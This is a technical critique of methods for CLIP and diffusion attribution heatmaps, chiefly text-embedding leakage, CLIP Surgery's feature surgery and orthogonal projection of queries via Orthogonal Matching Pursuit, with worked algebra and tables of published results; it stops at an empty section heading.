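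Two other dog patches, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), also have a value of 0.80 for "dog" and a ghost signal of 0.48 with the same pair of texts. In the first patch, the remainder adds another 0.48, so the value for "cat" is 0.96, higher than the value for "dog". In the second, the remainder contributes −0.48, so the value for "cat" is 0. With these text embeddings fixed, patches with a value of 0.80 for "dog" can have any value from 0 to 0.96 for "cat".

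With real CLIP scores, the remainder can vary even more. Scores in the bird experiment of Kazmierczak and colleagues averaged around 0.15 or lower. At a patch with a "dog" value of 0.15, the ghost signal for a cosine of 0.6 is 0.09, while the remainder could in principle contribute anything from −0.79 to 0.79. The actual range will be much smaller, but finding its size requires measurements on images.

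A few published examples suggest that the remainder can cancel a ghost signal. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows CLIP's activation maps for photographs in which a plane, a motorcycle or a bus dominates and a person is also present. The map for "person" highlights odd places outside the dominant object, but not the object itself. The cosine between "person" and "bus" is probably positive. If so, the lemma implies a positive ghost signal on the bus, which the remainder must offset in a linear map. The examples are too few to show how often this happens.

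The remainder can also carry the information that a user wants. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits CLIP's score into the direct contributions of individual image tokens, and then subtracts the heatmap of one text from that of another. The difference marks the areas that one text mentions and the other ignores. For a linear map,

V_B − V_A = f(image, b⊥) − (1 − cos θ) · V_A

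Subtracting all of V_A removes more than the ghost signal, so V_A appears in the difference with a negative sign. Wherever V_A is not negative, any positive value in the difference must come from the remainder.

Even a short remainder can change which region is selected. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, used an object detector to find the people in 263 photographs, an average of seven per photograph. CLIP then scored a crop of each person against a prompt, and the system chose the crop with the highest score. The text embeddings of "a person" and "a human" have a cosine of 0.94, which leaves a remainder of length 0.34, and the two prompts selected different people in 17 per cent of the photographs. Since every crop shows a person, the crops probably have similar scores for "a person", so a small contribution from the remainder can change which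 crop scores highest. Deka and colleagues also attribute the changes to selecting a single maximum, because small differences in score can then change the chosen region.

### The correlation test

To check their account, Bilgiç and colleagues compared the cosine similarity between two concepts' text embeddings with how much a negative prompt highlighted, measured as the area under its heatmap. They report a positive correlation for all five methods. The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variance in area that a linear fit on the cosine explains.

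| Method | Pearson r | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 12.4% |
| DAAM | 0.29 | 8.5% |
| AttentionCAM | 0.23 | 5.3% |
| LeGrad | 0.22 | 5.0% |
| CheferCAM | 0.18 | 3.2% |

The largest of the five p-values is about 1 in 100 million, so chance is a poor explanation for the correlations. But with roughly 1,000 pairs of concepts, even a weak correlation can produce p-values this small.

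Bilgiç and colleagues say the result confirms that leakage is "a primary cause of explanation hallucination", but a share of 3 to 12 per cent is weak support for that claim. Deka and colleagues found a stronger correlation. Over the 15 possible pairs of their six prompts, the cosine of the text embeddings explained 34 per cent of the variation in how often two prompts selected different people, yet they concluded that text similarity is insufficient to predict the outcome. They measured disagreement between choices, not the area of a heatmap, so the percentages are only loosely comparable.

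However, the low percentages do not show that leakage is rare. Suppose that every map for an absent concept were pure leakage, with an area equal to the cosine times the area of the present object's map. If the cosines were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and the areas of the present objects' maps were spread evenly and independently between 1 and 2, the cosine would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the leaked area and explain 20 per cent of its variance. The rest would come from differences in the areas of the present objects' maps.

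The claim that the text embeddings alone can predict the severity of hallucination is poorly supported. By r², a fair measure for this claim, the cosine leaves 88 per cent of the variance unexplained for Grad-CAM and 97 per cent for CheferCAM.

The ranking of the methods also offers little support for the linear account. If linearity were decisive, the methods closest to linear should show the strongest correlations. CheferCAM ranks last, as expected, but DAAM ranks second despite its softmax, ahead of LeGrad and AttentionCAM.

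The correlation could also arise because names that are close together in CLIP's text space often belong to things that look alike. A dog looks more like a wolf than like a violin, so on a photograph of a dog, an image encoder that detects fur and four legs could raise the "wolf" map through the remainder as well as through the shared direction. The highlighting would then increase with the cosine even if the ghost signal contributed little. The correlation test relates the cosine only to the sum of the ghost signal and the remainder. For the dot-product map, one could settle the question by computing the two separately for each image and comparing their sizes.

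## The direction that all prompts share, and subtracting it

Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine between the text embeddings of every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, 499,500 pairs in all. The average was 0.59, the median 0.61, the lowest 0.097 and the highest 1.00. Two classes with a cosine of 1.00 have the same text embedding, most likely because they have the same name. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. No change to the query could give such a pair different maps.

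Relatedness cannot explain most of the overlap, although Bilgiç and colleagues present these figures as evidence that related concepts share directions. About 400 of the ImageNet classes are animals, so nearly half of all pairs match an animal with a non-animal. Closely related pairs are rare. Even pairs drawn from the 120 or so dog breeds make up only 1.4 per cent of the total. Yet half of all pairs have a cosine above 0.61. If the names pointed in random directions in ViT-B/16's 512-dimensional space, about half of the cosines would be negative and nearly all would lie between −0.15 and 0.15.

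The simplest explanation is the common direction that nearly all text embeddings share. Its size follows from the average cosine. Let m be the plain average of the 1,000 class embeddings. Its squared length is the average of all dot products between them, including each embedding's product with itself, which is 1:

|m|² = (1 + 999 × 0.5925) / 1000 ≈ 0.593

So m has a length of 0.77, compared with about 0.03 if the embeddings pointed in random directions. Because each embedding has length 1, the length of m is also the average cosine between the embeddings and m. A class name is therefore closer on average to the direction of m (cosine 0.77) than to another class name (0.59).

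The examples of the ghost signal above gave "sheep" and "dog" a cosine of 0.6, which is the average for two ImageNet classes. If "violin" and "dog" also had a cosine of 0.6, "violin" would contain as much of "dog" as "sheep" does. A common direction could also explain why the standard methods highlight regions for "bird" in the photograph of a giraffe and a zebra.

The average m still carries some meaning from the class list. If four out of ten classes are animals, m is shifted towards animals. If every name is placed in the same template, such as "a photo of a …", the template probably adds to the overlap between prompts.

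### The modality gap and the narrow cone

An average cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, while two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The text embeddings therefore occupy a narrow cone around their common direction. Image embeddings lie in a different region, a separation known as the modality gap. Bilgiç and colleagues mention the gap, citing the 2022 paper *Mind the Gap*, but their lemma does not separate what all texts share from what two particular concepts share.

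The gap shows up in the scores. A text is usually far closer to another text, on any subject, than to a picture of the thing it names. The average cosine between two class names is about four times the image-text scores of around 0.15 in the bird experiment of Kazmierczak and colleagues.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Dhimoïla and colleagues (2026) that traced the modality gap in models with two encoders, like CLIP, to features that occur in only one modality and act as a bias for it. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned features.

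Saini and colleagues studied chat-style models, which pass image vectors to a language model. They computed the principal components of caption embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The top components were almost the same for captions from different datasets, while lower ones depended on the dataset. Removing the top components from the image vectors reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an object absent from the image from 52.8 to 45.6 per cent. The share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned also fell, from 77.9 to 75.1 per cent. The result is only an analogy for CLIP, because these components belong to the language model's space and describe variation around the average text embedding, not the average itself.

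CLIP's training loss barely penalizes a direction shared by all text embeddings if every image embedding has about the same inner product with it. Suppose we add the same vector u to every text embedding and ignore the rescaling to length 1. For an image with embedding v, every score changes by the same amount, ⟨u, v⟩, so the softmax over texts stays the same. The softmax over images changes only if ⟨u, v⟩ differs between images.

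The loss does not constrain individual patches in this way. One patch may respond strongly to u and its neighbour weakly, and this difference would then appear in every query's map.

### What an empty prompt highlights

If a common direction adds the same pattern to every map, the pattern should remain when the prompt names nothing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew maps for an empty string in *CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks*, the early version of their CLIP Surgery paper. CLIP still produces a text embedding for an empty string, from the start and end markers it adds to every text. These maps showed much the same noise spots in the same places as the maps for real class names.

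Li and colleagues found that the spots mostly stayed in place when the class changed. They use this to rule out two explanations. If the spots were wrong predictions, or marked related context such as a lake for "boat", they should move with the class. Li and colleagues instead attribute the spots to "redundant features". CLIP has to recognise a vast number of categories, each of which uses only a few features, and they argue that the remaining features still produce activations.

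The maps look similar in the examples, but Li and colleagues do not report a correlation between the empty prompt's map and the others. Their second piece of evidence is that maps improve after they subtract the shared part. Neither result explains why particular background patches respond to that part. The noise differs from the leakage that Bilgiç and colleagues describe because it appears on whichever patches respond to the common direction, and these may be patches of sky or of the dog.

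### Feature surgery is a change of query

CLIP Surgery has two parts. Architecture surgery changes how the image encoder computes its patch embeddings and does not change the text encoder. Feature surgery removes the features that the classes share.

For each patch i and class j, feature surgery multiplies the patch embedding pᵢ and the text embedding tⱼ coordinate by coordinate. A dot product would add up these products straight away. Feature surgery first averages them over all N classes, with a weight wⱼ for each class, and subtracts the average from the products of every class. Only then does it add up the coordinates. Since all these steps are linear in the text embeddings, the order makes no difference, and the new map for class c is

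mapᵢ = ⟨pᵢ, t_c⟩ − (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ ⟨pᵢ, tⱼ⟩ = ⟨pᵢ, t_c − m_w⟩

where m_w = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ tⱼ is a weighted average of the class embeddings. Li and colleagues describe the operation as one on combined image and text features, but by this algebra it is the ordinary dot-product map with a different query. Bilgiç and colleagues believe that their work is the first to modify the text embedding in order to improve attribution maps. In effect, feature surgery had done this in 2023.

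The weights are meant to emphasise "obvious" classes, the high-scoring ones that disturb the maps of others. Li and colleagues first compute

sⱼ = softmax of τ × ⟨v, tⱼ⟩ over the N classes

and then set wⱼ to sⱼ divided by the average of all the s values. The s values add up to 1, so their average is 1/N and wⱼ = N sⱼ. The N then cancels in the formula for m_w, which leaves m_w = Σⱼ sⱼ tⱼ.

With τ = 2, the value that Li and colleagues chose, these weights are almost equal. A class that scores 0.1 higher than another gets a weight e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as large. In a list of 59 classes, equal weights would be 1.7 per cent each, and a class that scored 0.1 above all the others would get 2.1 per cent. Feature surgery is therefore very close to subtracting a plain average, and the emphasis on obvious classes hardly matters. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that varying τ between 1 and 10 changed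 their contrast score by only 0.12 points. With a very large τ, however, the weighted average would become the embedding of the top-scoring class, and the map for that class would be zero everywhere.

The average depends on which classes are in the list. The demonstration script in xmed-lab's published *CLIP Surgery* code draws maps for "bench", "person", "ground" and "building" but averages over 59 class names. For a single prompt there is nothing to average, so the script subtracts the embedding of the empty string instead.

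Subtracting an average is also a standard way to prepare CLIP embeddings for other analyses. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* centres its embeddings of text and of geographic locations this way, and rescales them to length 1, because the two kinds do not fully align. It follows SpLiCE, a method that describes a CLIP image embedding as a sum of a few text concepts.

### What the subtraction improves and what it leaves alone

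Li and colleagues tested the two parts of CLIP Surgery with ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context, a dataset of photographs with labelled regions. They measured contrast as in their ECLIP paper, where a positive value means the map favours the object, and overlap as intersection over union with the object.

| Version | Contrast | Overlap | Recognition (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76 | 47.09 |
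| Architecture surgery | 31.15 | 43.47 | 47.09 |
| Architecture and feature surgery | 34.32 | 46.28 | 52.61 |

The table gives no results for feature surgery alone. Architecture surgery raises contrast by 47.88 points and overlap by 27.71, and adding feature surgery raises them by another 3.17 and 2.81. Most of the improvement for objects that are in the image therefore comes from changing the image encoder. The test does not cover absent objects, which are the main concern with leakage.

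The last column measures how well CLIP's scores pick out all the labels that apply to an image. Architecture surgery runs on a separate path and leaves those scores unchanged, so the rise from 47.09 to 52.61 comes from feature surgery alone. It is hard to attribute this rise to the subtraction itself, because Li and colleagues apply feature surgery in place of CLIP's usual softmax. A softmax makes the labels of one image compete with each other, and removing that competition could by itself help when several labels are correct.

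Li and colleagues warn that feature surgery is unsuitable for choosing a single label, or for any measure based on the ranking of classes. Feature surgery subtracts the same number from every class in an image, so it cannot change their order. It also subtracts the same number from every class at each patch of a map, so if "sheep" scores 0.06 less than "dog" at some patch, it still does afterwards. The formal criterion of Bilgiç and colleagues compares the means of two raw maps, so it would give the same result before and after feature surgery.

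The displayed maps can still change a lot, because the subtracted number differs from patch to patch. In the following example, the common part responds most strongly to a noisy patch of sky, and the part specific to "sheep" responds slightly to the dog.

| Patch | Common part | "dog" before | "dog" after | "sheep" before | "sheep" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
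| Grass | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

After subtraction and min-max rescaling, the "dog" map changes from 1, 0 and 1 to 1, 0 and 0. This removes the spot in the sky, as Li and colleagues intended. The "sheep" map changes from 0.7, 0 and 1 to 1, 0 and 0, so it was brightest in the sky and now marks only the dog. Because the image contains no sheep, removing the noise has made this map more misleading.

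### When projection and subtraction agree

OSP projects the query off a set of distractors, which are other concepts whose shared directions it is supposed to remove. Subtracting an average can give almost the same result, although it looks cruder. The following idealised calculation, which appears in neither paper, assumes that the query q and k distractors d₁ to d_k all have length 1 and that every pair of these vectors has the same cosine ρ.

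Since all the distractors stand in the same relation to the query, the projection subtracts the same multiple β of each, and the residual is

r = q − β(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)

The residual must be perpendicular to every distractor. Its dot product with any one of them is ρ − β(1 + (k − 1)ρ), and setting this to zero gives

β = ρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Because r is perpendicular to everything the projection subtracted, its squared length equals ⟨r, q⟩ = 1 − kβρ. Inserting β and simplifying gives

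|r|² = (1 − ρ)(1 + kρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Subtracting β times each of the k distractors is the same as subtracting kβ times their average. With ρ = 0.59, kβ is 0.59 for one distractor, 0.88 for five and 0.98 for 27. Projection therefore approaches mean subtraction, where the coefficient is 1, as distractors are added. Feature surgery also includes the query in its average, but with equal weights this only shortens the result without changing its direction.

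In this idealised case, each embedding is the sum of a common part of length 0.77 and a class-specific part of length 0.64. The class-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The table gives the share of the common part that remains in the query after projection, and the angle between the projected query and the mean-subtracted query.

| Distractors (k) | Length of residual | Common part left | Angle to mean subtraction |
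|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 41% | 27° |
| 5 | 0.69 | 12% | 8° |
| 27 | 0.65 | 2.5% | 1.7° |

With 27 distractors, the two queries are less than two degrees apart. For a linear map, only the query's direction affects the display, so the two heatmaps should be very similar. Adding more distractors would change little, because the residual cannot become shorter than 0.64, the length of the query's own part. Mean subtraction does not require solving equations or choosing which distractors to remove, so it is the baseline that projection must outperform.

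Projecting out a single distractor works differently, because it counts evidence for a dog against a sheep. The "sheep" embedding contains only the common part and its own part, so it has nothing specific to "dog" to remove. The ghost signal in the lemma does contain a dog-specific response, because it is a copy of the whole "dog" map, but the remainder contains the same response with a minus sign and cancels it. Projecting "sheep" off "dog" keeps only the remainder. The new query therefore has a component of −0.38 along the part that belongs to "dog" alone, which darkens patches that look specifically like a dog. This may well produce a better-looking "sheep" map.

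Cosines vary between real pairs of concepts, and projection helps most when two concepts are closer than average. Suppose "sheep" and "goat" have a cosine of 0.8, and both have an average overlap with m. Subtracting m from "sheep" reduces its dot product with "goat" from 0.8 to about 0.21. Dividing by the length of the shortened query gives a cosine of about 0.32. Projecting "goat" out of "sheep" instead makes the cosine exactly zero. For a pair with the average cosine of 0.59, subtracting m already brings the dot product to about zero, so projection adds little.

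Bilgiç and colleagues discard distractors whose cosine with the query is very high, to avoid deleting the query's own meaning. This precaution is sensible, but it also excludes some of the cases where projection would differ most from mean subtraction. They do not cite CLIP Surgery, and their main results compare OSP with the unmodified query, so an improvement could come from removing the overlap with particular distractors, the common direction, or both.

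## Removing shared directions from the query by orthogonal projection

Three years before OSP, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used projection to reduce bias in CLIP. A search for "a photo of a doctor" may return mostly men if the embedding of "doctor" lies closer to "man" than to "woman". Chuang and colleagues write prompts that name the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". They put the embeddings of these prompts into the columns of a matrix U and multiply the query embedding by

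P = I − U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

If U has a single column u of length 1, this gives t − ⟨t, u⟩u, which subtracts the shadow of t on u, as in the example with two arrows. If U has several columns, UᵀU contains their dot products with each other, and its inverse keeps the formula from subtracting the part they share more than once. The result Pt is perpendicular to every column of U.

A few prompts may describe an attribute badly, so Chuang and colleagues also calibrate the projection matrix. They use pairs of prompts that describe the same class with different attributes, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and adjust the matrix so that the two projected embeddings in each pair are close together. OSP does not calibrate its projection and removes the exact direction of each distractor's embedding.

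### Side effects of projection

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, object that projection also erases an attribute when the prompt states it. They put a debiased CLIP text encoder into Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated 100 images for each prompt, such as "a photo of a female doctor". Human workers labelled the gender of the person in each image. The original model always produced the requested gender. After projection, only 58 per cent of the images for female prompts and 79 per cent of those for male prompts matched. With SANER, their trained alternative, all the images matched for both genders.

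The same could happen with heatmaps. If a user asks for "a dog on a beach" and the distractor list contains "beach", projection removes part of what the user asked for.

Projection also changes how strongly the query overlaps with concepts that nobody put on the list. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show that for directions perpendicular to everything removed, any existing bias grows by the factor

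|t| / |Pt|

This factor is greater than 1 whenever projection removes anything, because projection shortens the vector without changing its overlap with those directions. Suppose "cat" and "lynx" have a cosine of 0.79, of which 0.59 comes from the common direction of all prompts and 0.20 from features specific to cats. If the distractors remove the whole common part but do not include "lynx", "cat" shrinks to a length of 0.64. Its cosine with "lynx" falls to 0.20 / 0.64 = 0.31, but the part of the cosine that comes from cat-like features rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

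Gerych and colleagues propose rotating the embedding instead, replacing the removed part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every unwanted attribute. This makes sense for reducing bias, where the aim is to treat "indoors" and "outdoors" alike. It would not suit attribution maps, because the map for a "cat" query that is equally similar to "dog" and "wolf" could still highlight both.

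### What the residual means

The vector left after projection is called the residual. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) develops a theory of what the residuals of text embeddings mean. The theory starts from the idea that "eggplant" resembles "tomato" more than "ennui" only because eggplants and tomatoes are both vegetables. Once we account for "vegetable", "eggplant" and "tomato" should be independent.

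To formalise this, take two embeddings a and b and a set C of other embeddings. Write a_C and b_C for the residuals of a and b after projection off everything in C. Then a and b are partially orthogonal given C if

⟨a_C, b_C⟩ = 0

If C contains one embedding c and all the vectors have length 1, the condition becomes ⟨a, b⟩ = ⟨a, c⟩⟨b, c⟩. If "eggplant" and "tomato" each had a cosine of 0.8 with "vegetable", they would be partially orthogonal given "vegetable" when the cosine between them was 0.64. Statisticians call the same calculation for random variables partial correlation.

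Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP's text embeddings of 49,815 English words, leaving out likely synonyms of each word they examined. In one experiment, they took nine categories of ten words each and projected the embedding of a category's name out of the words' embeddings. Cosine similarities usually fell more between words in that category than between words in other categories. Removing "food" also lowered the similarities between beverages, perhaps because "food" can mean nourishment in general.

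In another experiment, the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen words were projected out of other words' embeddings. The nearest neighbours were then scored for similarity using their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For 300 common nouns, the average similarity of the ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.34 to 0.42, so the residuals reflected meaning better than the original embeddings. This is probably because 50 random words have little in common beyond the direction all texts share, so projecting them out mainly removes that direction.

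Jiang and colleagues also searched for small sets of words that account for a word's overlap with the rest of the vocabulary. For "eggplant", the best sets included "purple" and "vegetable". After they projected out such a set, the residual of "eggplant" had a low average cosine with the residuals of random other words. Over 1,000 random target words, the average cosine was 0.345 when the search could choose from one candidate word and 0.008 when it could choose from ten.

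This result partly supports OSP, because a few well-chosen words can remove most of a query's average overlap with other words. But the part removed from "eggplant" includes purple and vegetable, which a person would look for in a photograph. Jiang and colleagues tested only text, so their results do not show whether the residual still matches pictures of eggplants.

CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions. There are many more words than that, so each word's embedding is likely to be a linear combination of others. Jiang and colleagues prove that any set of words that makes such an embedding partially orthogonal to all the rest must reproduce it exactly, which leaves a residual of zero. A method that projects out distractors therefore has to stop before it reaches complete independence.

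### How OSP computes the new query

OSP takes a query and a dictionary, which is a list of distractor embeddings called atoms. To decide which atoms to remove, Bilgiç and colleagues use Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), a greedy algorithm from signal processing. It works as follows:

1. Take the query embedding q, scaled to length 1, as the first residual.
2. Compute the dot product of the residual with every unused atom, and pick the atom with the largest absolute value.
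3. Project the original query off all the atoms picked so far, and take the result as the new residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen set contains T atoms.
5. Divide the residual by its length, and use it in place of the query.

If the columns of D are the atoms picked so far, the residual in step 3 is

r = q − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀq

This is the formula of Chuang and colleagues, with the picked atoms in place of the biased prompts. Once the set of atoms is fixed, the order in which OMP picked them does not affect the result. OSP adds an automatic choice of atoms and the use of the residual to draw a heatmap. Bilgiç and colleagues cite neither Chuang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues.

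In an example with invented numbers, the query is "sheep" = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and the dictionary contains "goat" = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "dog" = (1, 0, 0). "Sheep" has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with "goat" and 0.60 with "dog", so OMP picks "goat" first.

| Stage | Vector | Length | Dot product with "goat" | Dot product with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
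| Projected off "goat" | (0.15, −0.12, 0.64) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Projected off "goat" and "dog" | (0, 0, 0.64) | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by its length | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing "goat" also removes three quarters of the overlap with "dog", because the two atoms have a cosine of 0.6. Choosing atoms one at a time helps OMP avoid redundant ones. If the dictionary also contained "billy goat", with nearly the same embedding as "goat", its dot product with the new residual would be close to zero, so OMP would probably pick a different atom.

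The projection in step 3 starts from the original query in every round. In the first round, it subtracts 0.74 times "goat". In the second, it subtracts 0.60 times "goat" and 0.24 times "dog". Plain matching pursuit, an older algorithm, would keep the first subtraction and then subtract 0.15 times "dog" from the current residual. The result would no longer be perpendicular to "goat", because their dot product would be −0.09. *Blended Matching Pursuit* (2019) points out that the older algorithm may also have to pick the same atom again, which OMP avoids.

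The final query has a cosine of 0.64 with the original "sheep" query, which is an angle of about 50 degrees. This cosine always equals the length of the residual before the last step, so a shorter residual means OSP has turned the query further.

OMP is normally used to describe a signal as a combination of a few atoms, with the residual treated as the error. OSP instead keeps the residual as its query. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives two natural stopping points for OMP: when the atoms reproduce the signal exactly, or when no remaining atom correlates noticeably with the residual. Exact reproduction would leave OSP with no query, so Bilgiç and colleagues set the number of atoms T in advance.

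*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of OMP in this usual way. It describes directions inside CLIP's attention heads as sums of named concepts, such as "pink red" and "scarlet reds", and keeps the sum. The variant allows only positive coefficients, while OSP can also pick an atom whose dot product with the residual is strongly negative. Gentile and colleagues found that choosing atoms only to reduce the error can produce a set of unrelated concepts, so they added a term that favours related ones. Bilgiç and colleagues do not list the atoms OMP picked for their queries, so it is hard to tell whether "sheep" lost its overlap with goats or with something unrelated.

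For CLIP and SigLIP, the new query replaces t in the score, and the attribution method runs as usual. OSP needs no training and changes neither encoder. The division by length in step 5 changes the displayed map only for CheferCAM.

### Where the distractors come from

Bilgiç and colleagues tried four kinds of dictionary in their main experiments, which use ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

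The simplest dictionary consists of the 445 class names in this dataset, minus the target. Another adds related words from WordNet: broader terms, narrower terms, and siblings that share a broader term with the target. Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the other dictionaries from the same prompt. It asks for exactly 40 concepts of one or two words for each class, preferably concrete things that appear in photographs:

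- 15 look-alikes, which a viewer could mistake for the target
- 15 scene companions, which often appear in the same photograph
- 10 broader or narrower terms, five of each

The look-alikes are meant to keep a "sheep" map from marking a goat, and the scene companions are meant to keep a "boat" map from marking the water. The scene companions' names need not be close in meaning to "boat", so OMP may leave them out if the look-alikes overlap more with the query.

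Removing broader and narrower terms is harder to justify. A beagle is a dog, so if the photograph shows a beagle, a "dog" query with "beagle" removed may miss the object it should find. Removing a broader term, such as "vegetable" from an "eggplant" query, has a similar problem.

Synonyms are an extreme case of this risk. Bilgiç and colleagues left them out of the WordNet dictionary because removing a synonym could delete the target's own meaning. When they did include synonyms, the similarity cut-off filtered out most of them, but the rest lowered the overlap between map and object by an average of 1.33 points of mean intersection over union (mIoU). This is probably because little of the query remains after projection. Projecting "a person" off "a human" leaves about a third of the query vector's length, mostly the difference in wording. Projecting off a synonym with a lower cosine removes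 less of the vector, but it can still remove the part that matches the object in the image.

Dictionaries can also be much smaller. Bilgiç and colleagues used two objects from the image and one absent object in their user study, and at most four atoms per category in a test on object parts. A small dictionary works well if the user already knows what is in the picture. Otherwise, a large one is more likely to include the right distractor.

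### The cut-off and the number of atoms

To protect the target, OSP discards every atom whose cosine with the query exceeds a cut-off before OMP begins. Bilgiç and colleagues chose the cut-off and the number of atoms T separately for each combination of model, attribution method and dictionary. These are their settings for CLIP on ImageNet-Segmentation:

| Method | ImageNet names | ImageNet names and WordNet | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
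|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 3 atoms, 0.55 | 5 atoms, 0.50 | 27 atoms, 0.60 | 29 atoms, 0.70 |
| CheferCAM | 4 atoms, 0.55 | 5 atoms, 0.50 | 4 atoms, 0.70 | 10 atoms, 0.85 |
| AttentionCAM | 17 atoms, 0.50 | 6 atoms, 0.50 | 20 atoms, 0.80 | 28 atoms, 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 atoms, 0.50 | 17 atoms, 0.50 | 26 atoms, 0.65 | 32 atoms, 0.85 |

The cut-offs for the first two dictionaries are surprisingly low, below the median cosine of 0.61 between ImageNet class names. If the experiments used the same text encoder and wording as that measurement, a cut-off of 0.50 or 0.55 discards more than half of the class names for a typical query. These are the names closest to the query, so they probably include most of the related concepts. A "sheep" query would then keep its overlap with "goat", which could still cause leakage, and lose its overlap with less related concepts. That second overlap is mainly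 the common direction, which mean subtraction removes more simply.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that OSP works by removing the directions of related concepts. The cut-offs are higher for the dictionaries written by language models, so related concepts are more likely to stay in the dictionary. AttentionCAM with GPT-OSS 120B uses a cut-off of 1.00, which discards nothing.

Bilgiç and colleagues report that raising the cut-off above 0.9 often suppresses the maps for absent objects much more strongly. They accept less suppression to keep the maps for present objects accurate. The trade-off arises because projecting out an atom closer to the query removes more of the query itself. Removing a single atom with a cosine of 0.55 to the query leaves 84 per cent of the query's length, while removing one with a cosine of 0.95 leaves 31 per cent.

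The settings came from a grid search on 20 sample images, which selected for higher scores on positive prompts, lower scores on negative prompts and a higher AUROC. A difference such as 4 atoms for CheferCAM and 27 for LeGrad may therefore reflect those 20 images as much as the methods.

A separate test varied only the number of atoms, using LeGrad on CLIP with the Gemini dictionary. The gain in AUROC was 2.04 points with 3 atoms, peaked at 2.54 with 5 and fell to 1.78 with 80. The peak at 5 is consistent with the idealised calculation, in which five distractors remove 88 per cent of the common direction. But related concepts could produce the same pattern if the first few atoms covered most of what those concepts share with the query.

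OSP adds little computing time. With 512 dimensions and 8 atoms, Bilgiç and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 4.1 milliseconds per residual, depending on the hardware and the dictionary size (100, 1,000 or 5,000 entries). An Apple laptop processor was faster than an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, as can happen when a calculation is too small to use the card fully. These times cover only computing the residual. Writing the dictionary and encoding its words take extra time, but for CLIP and SigLIP, a user can do this once per query and reuse the result for every image.

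### A variant for diffusion models

Stable Diffusion has no single score between a text and an image, so OSP cannot replace the query in the same way. DAAM's maps come from cross-attention instead. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) gives the formula for the attention weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each row of Q, called a query, comes from one position in the image, and each row of K, called a key, comes from one word of the prompt. Both are vectors of length d. The dot product of an image position's query with a word's key determines the word's attention weight at that position.

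Each attention head in each layer uses its own learned matrix to turn word embeddings into keys, so "sheep" and "dog" may have similar keys in one head and quite different keys in another. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses such differences by projecting concept words into each head's key space to find which heads respond most to which concepts.

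In every layer and head, Bilgiç and colleagues compute the keys of the target and the distractors, change the target's key, and then apply the softmax using the changed key. The method for CLIP needs only a single projection.

They also apply DAAM to existing photographs, whereas Tang and colleagues designed it for images that Stable Diffusion generates. To do this, their code encodes the photograph in Stable Diffusion's internal format, adds a little noise and runs one denoising step. The map is computed from the attention weights of that single step rather than those of a whole generation process.

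The paper gives two versions of the change to the key. In the main text, the new key is the OMP residual, as for CLIP. The appendix gives a different formula, where k is the target's key and the sum runs over the distractors:

k′ = k − β × (sum of the projections of k onto each distractor's key)

The experiments used a weight β between 0.1 and 0.5. This version weakens the overlap without removing it. With β = 0.1, the dot product of the "sheep" vector from the earlier example would fall from 0.74 to 0.63 with "goat" and from 0.60 to 0.50 with "dog".

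The appendix formula projects onto each distractor separately and adds the results, so it repeatedly counts the parts that distractors share. At β = 1, the "sheep" vector would have dot products of −0.36 with "goat" and −0.45 with "dog". With many distractors, even a small β can remove too much. If every pair among the target and 24 distractors had the same cosine, β = 0.1 would make the new key's dot product with each distractor negative once that cosine exceeded 0.39. Bilgiç and colleagues used β = 0.1 and 24 atoms for DAAM with the Gemini dictionary on ImageNet-Segmentation, but they do not report the cosines between keys.

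They call β the "OMP substitution weight", which suggests that the code may instead compute the joint projection as OMP does and subtract a fraction β of it. In that case, β = 0.1 would reduce the overlap with every chosen distractor by exactly 10 per cent, however many there are. The DAAM variant could therefore change the query slightly or strongly, depending on which formula the code uses.

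## What the orthogonality guarantee covers, and what it does not

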